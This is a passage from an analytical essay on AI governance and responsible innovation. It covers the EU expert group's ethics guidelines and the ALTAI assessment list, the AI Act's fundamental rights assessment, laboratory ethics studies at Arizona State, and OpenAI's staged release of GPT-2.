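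These changes affected the first two parts of the text, so the statement that those parts were not open to consultation is wrong for the process as a whole. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, also noted that the final text covers existing law and conflicts between requirements in more detail.

Casiraghi's related objection, that commenters could only offer feedback which the authorities could accept or ignore, is stronger. Smuha says that the Commission included society at large through the AI Alliance, but the platform had about 3,500 members in 2019 and anyone could join. There were about as many comments as participants in the Montreal workshops, but the commenters filled in an online form and never had to hear one another's arguments.

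### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The group disagreed most sharply about uses of AI that it might reject altogether. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, led the work on these "red lines". The law firm Freshfields reported that a leaked early draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory".

Metzinger later said in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) that the group's chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed in, he said.

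The public draft of December 2018 has a section on "critical concerns". It covers identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, large-scale scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and possible long-term risks such as artificial consciousness. The group said its members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were and asked readers for their views.

The draft is cautious in places where the group could simply have called for a ban. The group wrote that scoring citizens "endangers" their freedom, especially if the authorities do it disproportionately or without a clear purpose. It also wrote that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race but might reduce civilian casualties. One flat prohibition remained, in a passage on citizens' rights, where the group said that governments should never subject people to systematic scoring.

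In the final version, the critical concerns moved to the last section, which also gives examples of beneficial uses. Casiraghi, citing Metzinger, says a section on red lines in the public draft disappeared from the final text. This chronology is slightly wrong, because the red lines were removed before the public draft came out, and the critical concerns remained in the final version in some form.

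Metzinger gives the losing side's account of the argument. The leaked text and the published draft confirm that the group replaced a list of prohibited uses with a list of concerns, but they do not show who insisted on the change. Smuha says that members often did not split along the lines of industry, academia and civil society, but she is describing other disputes, about general intelligence and beneficence, so this does not contradict him. She argues that the consensus rule stopped any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views. The rule also gave each set a veto, which industry used against the list of prohibited uses if Metzinger is right.

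### Industry's share of the seats

EUobserver counted 26 business representatives, 21 academics, six people from civil society organisations and three from public agencies. That adds up to 56 members rather than 52, probably because some left and others replaced them. Three people listed for the first meeting are not on the December draft's list. EUobserver also reported, citing internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for fewer companies and more civil society groups.

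Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation complained that six civil society members were far too few. His organisation got a place only when one of its member unions gave up its seat. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs the industry association DigitalEurope, considered the group very diverse.

Counting members by category also understates the group's links to industry. At least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and another academic member, Andrea Renda, held a chair at the College of Europe that Google paid for. Both denied that the money had influenced their advice. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders cannot check how it handled such cases.

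Google's representative proposed copying a passage from the company's principles into the group's text, but other members refused. Köszegi told EUobserver that nothing was wrong with the passage itself, but that people were angry because Google's conduct differed from its principles.

### Ethics washing

A company or government engages in ethics washing when it adopts ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The scholar Ben Wagner argued in a 2018 essay that ethics could become an escape from regulation. Metzinger applied the term to the Guidelines in a newspaper article when they came out in April 2019, although he also considered them the best document of their kind in the world.

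The suspicion predates the AI guidelines. In 1991 the Commission set up the EGE's predecessor, a group of six advisers on the ethics of biotechnology, while it was promoting genetic engineering in agriculture despite public resistance. Casiraghi quotes the Greens in the European Parliament, who complained in 1992 that many campaigners saw the group as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". The Parliament later criticised the advisers for focusing too much on the interests of research, and this criticism contributed to their replacement by the EGE in 1997.

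Smuha replies that the Commission had asked the AI HLEG for voluntary guidelines and that such groups have no power to make law, so she thinks critics of the Guidelines' status should have complained to the Commission. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that no one had promised to hold off on new ones. She also points out that, after many people objected in the consultation that the draft confused ethics with law, the group set up a small legal task force to remove anything in the text that could support that reading.

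Her best evidence is the group's second document, its policy recommendations of June 2019. In it, the group asked the EU to consider binding rules for the critical concerns, as well as mandatory audits and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A group whose purpose was to prevent regulation would probably not have asked for it three months after publishing its Guidelines. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some of the uses that Metzinger wanted ruled out, including certain kinds of social scoring.

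Smuha worked for the Commission during the drafting and had reason to defend it. Voluntary guidelines can also delay a law without preventing it, and nobody knows whether the EU would have acted sooner without them. Still, the charge is weaker against the AI HLEG than against a company that publishes principles and lobbies against legislation.

### Old problems in a new field

Casiraghi argues more broadly that AI ethics in the EU has repeated problems of method, expertise and public participation that bioethics, technology assessment and RRI had left unsolved.

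On method, Casiraghi objects that the Guidelines turn fundamental rights, which people can enforce in court, into vague principles such as the prevention of harm. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a member in the expert group, was more favourable, arguing that the principles gain force from their basis in human rights. The final text partly meets Casiraghi's objection by separating law from ethics. His concern about the word "principle" is still fair, since a developer may read "prevention of harm" as a general good intention and overlook the specific rights behind it.

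He objects that the Commission appoints advisers for their specialised knowledge and then presents their conclusions as the shared values of all Europeans. Those conclusions can depend on who is appointed. The dispute over the red lines supports his objection, because a group with fewer companies might have kept them.

On participation, Casiraghi compares the Guidelines to the way officials once explained opposition to GM food. The officials assumed that people objected because they did not understand the science, and that better information would win them over. The group that wrote the Guidelines focused on trust instead, warning that without it people might not take up AI and society would then lose the benefits. In Casiraghi's view, both approaches treat public reluctance as an obstacle to remove, when it might be a reason to reconsider the technology. The comparison is persuasive but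 a little unfair, because the group also wrote that AI should be "demonstrably worthy of trust", which puts the burden of earning trust on those who make and use it.

His argument is mainly about recurring patterns, which can recur without anyone passing them on. But the documents show that some ideas did pass from one field to another. The principles came from medical ethics by way of AI4People, while van den Hoven's statement and van de Poel's way of turning values into requirements came from Delft. RRI had also promised citizens' panels and the questioning of an innovation's purpose, but neither carried over.

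Casiraghi recommends that ethics bodies show their disagreements openly instead of insisting on consensus. The AI HLEG's rules already allowed this. If consensus failed, the group could vote by simple majority, and dissenting members had the right to attach their reasons to the report. All the members, including Metzinger, signed the Guidelines, and none attached a dissent.

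## The EU assessment list, from pilot to AI Act

The expert group had doubts about publishing the last part of its Guidelines, the assessment list for developers. Smuha reports that the members had meant to try the questions on a few real systems before the final version came out. The nine-month timetable left no time for this, so no organisation had yet used the questions.

The members proposed publishing the list anyway in April 2019 and letting organisations test it afterwards. The European Commission agreed and extended the group's mandate by a year.

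### The pilot

The Commission ran the pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They could fill in an online survey, share their experience on the European AI Alliance platform, or volunteer for an in-depth interview. Smuha writes that the aim was to reach public and private organisations of different sizes in many fields. None of the three channels was designed to find people affected by AI, such as loan applicants whom a system had rejected.

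*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group's website, sorts the participants' criticisms into feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules and good practice. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, and let users skip questions that did not apply to them. It also cut adjectives open to different interpretations and separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly.

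Most of these changes made the questionnaire easier to fill in. The pilot was also supposed to help the group adapt the list to different uses, because its members doubted that one set of questions could suit every system. The group did this only to a limited extent. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020 as a single list for all sectors, from which organisations could pick the relevant parts.

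ALTAI is available as a document and as a web tool built by a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. Users work through the seven requirements and rate themselves on each, from "non-existing" to "fully adequate". The tool then produces a diagram of the scores and a list of recommendations. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on hospital AI, counts 63 questions and warns that a plain yes or no is not enough. Answering them properly takes knowledge of fundamental rights, cybersecurity and safety standards, and few people have all of it.

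### A braking system, question by question

Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. Its radar looks for objects that the car will hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a person, and the car brakes if there is one. Borg and colleagues imagined a supplier, "Company X", that would develop SMIRK for a carmaker, and worked out what the company would have to do to satisfy the list. The table gives some of their answers and what each would leave undecided.

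| Subject of the question | Company X's answer | What it commits the company to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers relying too much on the system | Show when SMIRK is working within the conditions it was designed for | Sending that information to the rest of the car | Whether the carmaker displays it, and whether drivers notice |
| A fallback plan | A "safety cage" rejects unfamiliar images and hands control to the driver | Building and testing the cage | Whether a driver can react in the seconds that remain |
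| Accuracy | Measure it continuously and hire outside testers | Keeping records and sharing them with the carmaker | How many missed pedestrians or false alarms are acceptable |
| Unfair bias | Train on images of a broad range of people and test for bias | Collecting the data and running the tests | How large a difference between groups would stop the release |
| Taking part in the design | Involve groups representing children, wheelchair users, older people and ethnic minorities | Consulting them about the training data | Whether they can change anything else |

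The question about accuracy involves a trade-off, because reducing false alarms means missing more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues considered false alarms the main hazard, since a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, while needless sudden braking could cause a rear-end crash. Under ALTAI, the company measures both kinds of error, but the company and the carmaker decide how to balance them without input from pedestrians.

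The question on fairness is similar. Company X has to write down a definition, and chooses the absence of "unwanted bias" that systematically disadvantages some groups. Somebody still has to decide which bias is unwanted. Borg and colleagues criticised ALTAI for demanding a definition without offering any to choose from.

They judged that none of the questions about the environment, work and society applied to SMIRK, since a supplier of one component cannot determine how automated driving will affect truck drivers' jobs. This is reasonable for one company, but the carmaker could make much the same argument, and then no one would answer those questions.

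They also found that certification under existing car safety standards would cover most of the technical questions. ALTAI's main additions were therefore on data, privacy and fairness, where the older standards were weaker. They recommended separate versions for different industries, which the pilot had not produced. They also recommended versions for different stages of development, because many questions were worded as if the product already existed.

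### Ethical impact assessment

Researchers in EU projects had been developing longer procedures for the same purpose for about a decade. An ethical impact assessment examines a project's possible ethical consequences while the project can still change. In 2011 David Wright, of the London consultancy Trilateral, published a version for information technology. He organised it around the four principles of medical ethics, with a separate section on privacy. It gave developers questions to answer in consultation with stakeholders and listed methods for consulting them, including consensus conferences.

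The EU-funded project SATORI, led by Philip Brey, turned the idea into a general procedure, which the European standards body CEN published in 2017. Assessors first decide whether a project needs an assessment and how thorough it should be. They then plan the assessment, use foresight and consultation to identify possible impacts, judge how serious these are, propose remedies and have the work reviewed.

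For SMIRK, such an assessment might have considered whether drivers would pay less attention to the road once they trusted the brakes, and whether streets would become harder to use for people the camera recognises poorly. ALTAI also covers over-reliance, but its authors chose its topics in advance. An ethical impact assessment includes identifying the topics, which brings it closer to the anticipation and inclusion of responsible innovation. It also takes longer and requires expertise, whereas a small company can complete ALTAI in a few meetings.

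Wright's framework and the EU Guidelines both draw on medical ethics, so they could have similar structures without one having influenced the other. The expert group's account of ALTAI's development mentions neither Wright nor SATORI. The better-documented connection is Brey, who worked on SATORI, then SIENNA, and then the Commission's guidance on ethics by design.

### Trials and reviews

The largest published trial took place in the Human Brain Project. In January 2021 ethics reviewers told the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness, and referred it to ALTAI. Stahl and Leach turned the list into an online survey, which they sent to all parts of the project that autumn and reported in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (2022). They received 129 replies and later obtained permission to publish 115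 of them.

Of those 115 respondents, 75 said they did not work with AI. Another 26 did, but said their systems were not "significant". A significant system was one designed to interact with people in ways that could affect them or society. The remaining 14 answered the questions on ethics. Eight thought their system could do damage if it failed or someone misused it, and six thought it could be used maliciously. Four said their training data might be biased or lack diversity, and two thought their system could affect privacy or personal integrity.

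The written answers were often thin. When asked how they had dealt with possible discrimination, one researcher replied only "Fundamental problem of AI". Another, asked how AI ethics had entered the development of a system, wrote "not at all" and explained that the team was training a neural network and had no ethical concerns. Several said everything would depend on later applications. Others described sensible precautions, such as building a shutdown mechanism for a robot arm and leaving the final decision about a patient to doctors.

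Stahl and Leach draw three criticisms from this:

- The researchers had to decide for themselves whether their work counted as AI and whether it was significant, and they were unsure. Anyone who said no escaped the remaining questions.
- Nobody can predict the uses of basic research accurately. Some people respond by worrying about everything, and others by ignoring consequences altogether.
- ALTAI helps people find problems but gives them much less help in solving them, or in deciding when a solution is good enough.

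They still think the list is useful for making researchers consider such issues, provided that other rules and procedures then take over. Their version was not a full test of ALTAI, because they changed some questions, asked individuals although the expert group recommends teams from several disciplines, and skipped the separate assessment of fundamental rights that should come first. They also belonged to the project's own ethics programme. They expect other EU projects to take the same shortcuts, and they are probably right, because Horizon Europe's guidance "strongly encouraged" applicants to use ALTAI and a survey is the easiest way for a large consortium to comply.

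Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, used the web tool as intended, on health technologies for older people. Three of seven pilots in the EU project SHAPES met the conditions for the study. They dealt with neurodegenerative disease, physical rehabilitation at home and the exchange of health data across borders. The leader of each pilot completed the questionnaire, and the researchers discussed the results with the teams in online workshops. The participants found the tool reliable and easy to use.

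The three pilots received 43 recommendations on fairness and diversity, far more than on any other requirement. But they scored lowest on technical robustness and safety, for which two of the three received no recommendations. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a similar mismatch for a factory assistant. The assistant scored lower on human oversight and on social and environmental well-being, and the tool offered no advice on either. Such mismatches could easily mislead a developer deciding what to fix first.

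Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) reviewed the tool in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* and found that it does not show users how much each question contributes to the score or how it uses written answers. It also treats all risks alike, so software that assigns aircraft seats faces the same standard as software that flies the aircraft. A company can skip the fundamental rights assessment, or do badly in it, without losing any points. Companies also assess themselves, with no independent auditor and no way to compare their results with those of similar firms.

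Radclyffe and colleagues nevertheless call ALTAI a great step in the right direction, because it moved the discussion from principles to procedures that an organisation either has or lacks. Gavornik, Podrouzek and colleagues reached a similar view in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, after working with several AI teams. They would keep ALTAI as the core of an assessment and add a stakeholder analysis, a map of where the system's data goes, and a way to manage the risks identified.

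### Did any system change?

Since these studies mostly examine the questionnaire, they contain little about what developers did after answering it. Company X is fictional, so its answers are plans. Rajamäki and colleagues list the advice their pilots received, and Stahl and Leach promised to follow up with the researchers whose answers showed gaps.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports a change made in response to ALTAI results. It concerns AgeX, which estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. AgeX scored lowest on human agency and oversight and on social and environmental well-being. Its developers responded to the first score by adding a disclaimer to the software, affirming their respect for human autonomy. On the environment, they wrote about the need to assess and reduce the system's impact. They concluded that the other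 five requirements called for no changes.

This barely meets the standard of effect. Some authorities use dental X-rays to decide whether a young migrant without papers is a child. A disclaimer does not give that person a way to challenge the estimate, or oblige an official to consider other evidence.

There may be better examples that nobody has published. Companies have little reason to describe the faults they found in their own products, and a team that answers the questions early may avoid a mistake without recording it. The published evidence comes almost entirely from researchers, many of them with EU funding. It supports the claim that people have used ALTAI, but provides very little information about whether their systems improved as a result.

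### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

In October 2020, three months after ALTAI appeared, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI and robotics and attached a complete draft. Members adopted the request by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, on the same day as a resolution on liability that rejected legal personality for AI. The text mentioned responsible research and innovation (RRI), which makes it one of the few documented links between RRI and proposals for AI legislation. The draft would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to comply with ethical principles. National authorities would have checked whether they did, and those who passed could have applied for a European certificate of ethical compliance.

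Although the Parliament refers to RRI in its work on this subject, Casiraghi places that work within what he calls the dominant account of AI ethics, in which rapid technical development is more or less inevitable and ethics is a way to manage its risks.

The Commission published its own proposal in April 2021, based on EU product safety law. The proposal banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for high-risk systems and left most others alone. It omitted the certificate of ethical compliance and the reference to RRI.

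The expert group's influence on the AI Act is much clearer. The European Commission says that the seven requirements guided its plans for legislation, and several of them, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, became legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists all seven as non-binding principles from the 2019 Guidelines and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Social and environmental well-being, the item on the list closest to RRI's concern with the purpose of innovation, did not become a general requirement for high-risk systems and remained mostly optional.

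The four dimensions of responsible innovation survive to very different degrees in the Act as adopted in 2024:

| Dimension | Nearest provision | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Providers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Binding |
| Responsiveness | Providers must correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Binding, but only for breaches of the Act |
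| Inclusion | Codes of conduct can promote stakeholders' participation in design | Voluntary |
| Reflexivity | No duty on developers to question their own aims; legislators ruled out certain uses themselves | None |

The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. This is sensible for a law on products, but RRI was meant to work at the research stage. The phrase "responsible innovation" appears in a recital on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision, but without any of the methods that usually go with it.

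### Article 27

ALTAI's users were supposed to begin with a fundamental rights impact assessment, covering discrimination, children, data protection and freedoms such as expression. Radclyffe and colleagues noted that private companies rarely did such assessments. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to do a version of one. The requirement covers most high-risk AI that public bodies and private providers of public services use, and AI that companies use to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

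Suppose a city wants software to help decide who is eligible for housing benefit. Before first using it, the city must describe how the software will fit into its procedures and how long and how often it will be used. The city must identify the groups likely to be affected, perhaps tenants with irregular incomes or poor command of the language, and the specific harms they could face, such as losing a home after a wrong refusal. It must also explain how staff will supervise the software and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products.

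The city assesses a particular use of the software, with its own staff and residents in mind, which the developer could never do. But the city is still judging itself, because the authority receives the results and does not have to approve them. The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office to write a template questionnaire, which could turn the assessment into another form to fill in. Public bodies must publish a summary in an EU database, which would at least give tenants' organisations something to criticise.

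The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such assessment. The Parliament added one in June 2023 that was stricter than the final version. Larger deployers would have had to try to involve representatives of the affected groups and give them six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have been barred from using the system. This second duty would have given legal force to the Guidelines' advice not to proceed when no acceptable balance exists, and it was the closest the legislation came to responsiveness in the RRI sense. The governments and the Parliament left both duties out of the final article. A recital says only that deployers could involve affected groups where appropriate.

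Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the Parliament adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. These delayed parts of the Act, simplified obligations for smaller organisations, and extended the restrictions on harmful uses to non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) reports that the deadline for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is now 2 December 2027. Article 27 covers only uses on that list, so its duties should start on the same day. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says the Act should take full effect in 2028.

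Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time. Because of the delay, the city in the example can introduce its software in December 2026 without assessing the effect on tenants' rights, which Article 27 would otherwise require it to do. Data protection law may still require the city to assess how the software handles tenants' personal data.

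## Arizona State University, laboratory studies and the staged release of GPT-2

In Europe, RRI reached AI mostly through the Commission's grants and advisory groups. The best-documented American connection is through Arizona State University, which in the 2000s housed one of two national centres for the social study of nanotechnology. David Guston and his colleagues there developed anticipatory governance, the attempt to manage a technology while people can still shape it. Guston later supervised a doctoral student, Miles Brundage, who joined the AI company OpenAI and took part in its decisions about releasing the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

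### A social scientist in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a colleague of Guston's, turned the integration part of anticipatory governance into a method called socio-technical integration research (STIR). According to the grant record on Grantome, a database of US research grants, he developed STIR's central exercise during a 33-month study of a laboratory.

Funders decide whether a project starts, and regulators judge the resulting product. In between, researchers choose materials, equipment and what to measure, usually without anyone outside the laboratory noticing. Fisher calls this stage the midstream and adjustments to those choices "midstream modulation".

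The social scientist joins a laboratory for 12 weeks, watches the work and regularly discusses a current decision with the researcher making it. They talk about what prompted the decision, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes of each. For example, a chemist might have picked a solvent because it is cheap and quick. Over several conversations, the chemist might mention the people who handle the waste and begin to see a second solvent as a real option. The social scientist does not recommend either solvent.

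*Sociotechnical Integration Research* describes three stages in this process. Social and ethical factors first influence the work without the researchers noticing. The researchers then recognise these factors, and finally take them into account deliberately.

Fisher's first study, with the engineer Roop Mahajan, aimed only to make researchers aware that they could decide differently. According to the summary in *Nanotechnology and Society*, the conversations did not hamper the research, and one researcher changed several decisions because of them.

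### Lab coats, detergent and a newsletter

The US National Science Foundation then funded a larger trial, which Fisher and Guston (2011) describe in *STIR*, their annual report to the foundation. Ten doctoral students from nine universities in six countries each worked in two comparable laboratories, so the core project covered about twenty laboratories. For all but one student, the two laboratories were in different countries.

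The most common result was a change in how researchers described their work. The head of a genetics laboratory told one student, Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here", and the bench scientists said much the same. Later, in the middle of a conversation with her, one participant exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston treat this recognition as a precondition for changing anything. They also report several changes in practice:

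- After a student questioned safety practices in a presentation, several biologists started wearing lab coats again.
- A researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question, and the researcher said the whole discussion might have been a "waste of time".
- A researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle had found none, so he switched to the dry cycle, where the results were much more revealing. The switch had come up earlier in the set questions.
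- Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

These are modest changes, and the first two concern safety inside the laboratory. One student came closer to questioning the purpose of the research when she told a group that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions. The director accepted there might be a tension and suggested it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. Fisher and Guston do not report that the group did so.

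The evidence is limited because the laboratories had agreed to host a visitor and were probably more open to the exercise than most. The students who ran the conversations also recorded the results, and much of what they recorded was what researchers said about themselves. The pairs of laboratories allowed comparisons between countries, but both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so the studies could not show what would have happened without one. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some changes had lasted. He thought changes lasted only when they fitted the graduate student's own reasons for doing the research.

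Even so, this is better evidence of effect than most AI guidelines have, because it connects particular conversations to particular changes. But it comes from other sciences, including genetics, physics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The method's documented link to AI is slight. Author notes published by EASST, the European association for science and technology studies, list Fisher alongside Cynthia Pickering, an engineer whose 35 years in industry included work on AI, but this is not evidence that an AI team used the method.

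### Brundage's verdict on AI governance

Brundage's thesis committee consisted of Guston, Fisher, the scenario specialist Lauren Keeler and Joanna Bryson, who had helped write the British Principles of Robotics. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) used the four dimensions of responsible innovation to judge how people were governing AI.

| Dimension | Verdict | Some of the evidence |
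|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Underdeveloped | A 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks only in passing, though they soon dominated the field |
| Inclusion | Too narrow | White House workshops in 2016 consisted largely of lectures; AI researchers mostly took "inclusion" to mean the diversity of their own profession |
| Reflexivity | Too low | In a survey, AI researchers wrongly assumed that colleagues shared their expectations about the pace of progress |
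| Responsiveness | Minimal | The Asilomar principles were too abstract to guide daily work, and a company promoted its robot Sophia as a being with interests of its own, despite the British rule against deception |

He compared AI with two fields that did better. Energy policy had official statistics, shared scenarios and an international panel that collected expert opinion on the climate, so analysts could at least see where they disagreed. NASA had brought members of the public together to discuss asteroids while it was choosing between real options. The White House workshops had no comparable decision to inform.

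Brundage also wrote that the discussions of RRI and of AI governance had run "mostly independently", and gave his own 2015 proposal for responsible innovation in AI as the main exception. *Towards European Anticipatory Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) report on a September 2019 workshop in Berlin, gives this view some support. It recommended merging the debate on AI ethics with RRI, which suggests that the two were not already connected.

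### Two workshops and two models

Brundage then tried three methods that he called RRI-inspired. For the first, scenario planning, he and Keeler gathered 11 people in Oxford in June 2017. The group picked two major uncertainties: whether countries and companies would compete or cooperate over AI, and whether governments would treat it as a security matter. It combined these into four possible futures. In one, which participants called "Nice Happy-Clappy World", companies sold rival products but shared their research. In another, governments nationalised AI and restricted exports.

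One participant reported a better appreciation of China's role, and another began to consider a wider variety of scenarios. A third participant had learned something but could not say whether it had affected their preferences. Brundage had predicted that the exercise would make people less confident in their forecasts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants' average confidence was 58.75 before and 58.59 afterwards. The group was too small for a statistical test to detect much, and it consisted mostly of white men who already worked on AI. It also ran out of time to finish the scenarios.

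Expert elicitation, the second method, is a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments. In February 2017 Brundage and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together about three dozen specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, counterterrorism and machine learning to discuss deliberate misuse of AI. On the second day the participants rated possible countermeasures for usefulness and practicality. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, warned about faked media and machine-written text. The participants had not foreseen some specific uses, such as putting an ex-partner's face into a pornographic video.

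When the organisers circulated drafts, AI researchers objected most to recommendations about openness. Publishing everything was the norm in the field, and even specialists disagreed about whether it should remain so. Nine people answered surveys both before and after the Oxford workshop. Four wanted the AI community to become mostly closed, three wanted it mostly or completely open, and two wanted an even mixture.

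The third method, formal modelling, had mixed results. With David Kristoffersson, Brundage tried to simulate what happens when AI developers share their research. If a developer with a capability of 10 shares everything with one at 20, a combined capability of 30 would count twice whatever both already know, while 20 would assume that the weaker developer can absorb everything and the stronger learns nothing. The program often gave implausible results and they never finished it, but Brundage did learn that hardly anyone had specified what openness was supposed to do.

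Brundage also used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to question talk of an "AI arms race". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. He suggested that AI might be closer to a Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. For example, suppose both sides get 4 if they cooperate and 2 if they both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is then the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. If AI development is like this, making promises credible could change the result. One researcher told Brundage that the comparison had prompted different questions, the only kind of evidence he offers for its usefulness.

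### Four sizes of one model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given an opening sentence, it could produce several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Brundage co-wrote, announced the model on 14 February. OpenAI foresaw that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and fraudulent emails, so the company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one.

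OpenAI at first decided to withhold the full GPT-2 model. According to MIT Technology Review, it adopted what it called "staged release" only in May. The table lists the four sizes of the model by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
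| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

Brundage gives two reasons for releasing a model in stages. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so a developer that releases a small version first can still stop. The developer can also learn from how people use the smaller versions. He supports the first point with the final release in November, when a public website was offering the full model to anyone with an internet connection within an hour.

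In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change the plan. This resembles the stage-gate for the British balloon trial, except that OpenAI itself judged whether its own release should go ahead.

Four outside institutions studied the larger models before the public could use them. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the models' text. In an early experiment, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. In a later comparison, readers gave the output of the three larger versions, from smallest to largest, credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last doubling in size had therefore raised credibility only slightly,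 which OpenAI gave as a reason for publishing the full version.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output. OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model about 95 percent of the time. If it made mistakes as often with human writing, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

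In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and fraud, but had found no working operation. This could mean that the forecasts were exaggerated, that the delay had helped, or that the misuse was too small or too well hidden to notice. The Cornell and Middlebury studies showed that misuse was possible, but many people had taken a stronger claim from the February announcement.

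### Publicity, reproducibility and copying

Critics suspected that OpenAI was advertising its model by calling it dangerous. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, described a flurry of stories about research becoming "too dangerous to release". That phrase went further than OpenAI's announcement, which referred to "concerns about malicious applications". The decision brought publicity, but that is weak evidence of the motive, and OpenAI could have had the attention without organising nine months of studies.

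The objection about reproducibility is harder to answer. Outside researchers could check the results or study the full model's faults only if OpenAI chose them as partners. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai published the day after the announcement, set out the case for release because its author thought it had received little careful attention. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the full model, and agreed that judging malicious uses takes people from several disciplines.

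Defenders of release also pointed out that society had adapted to Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The most practical objection to staged release was that others could copy the model. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had said in February that others would be able to reproduce its work, so it had hoped only to gain time. But after August, withholding the original could have done little to protect the public. Brundage accepts that staged release suits only systems that are predictably expensive to build. A new algorithm would be much harder to withhold,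 because anyone who read about it could use it.

The delay affected how at least a few well-funded laboratories published. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their model Grover in stages and gave researchers early access. Salesforce published a detailed justification for releasing its model, CTRL. OpenAI exchanged views with these organisations and with Facebook, and proposed that developers tell one another before publishing similar systems. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, began a wider discussion of publication norms.

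### Did RRI shape the decision?

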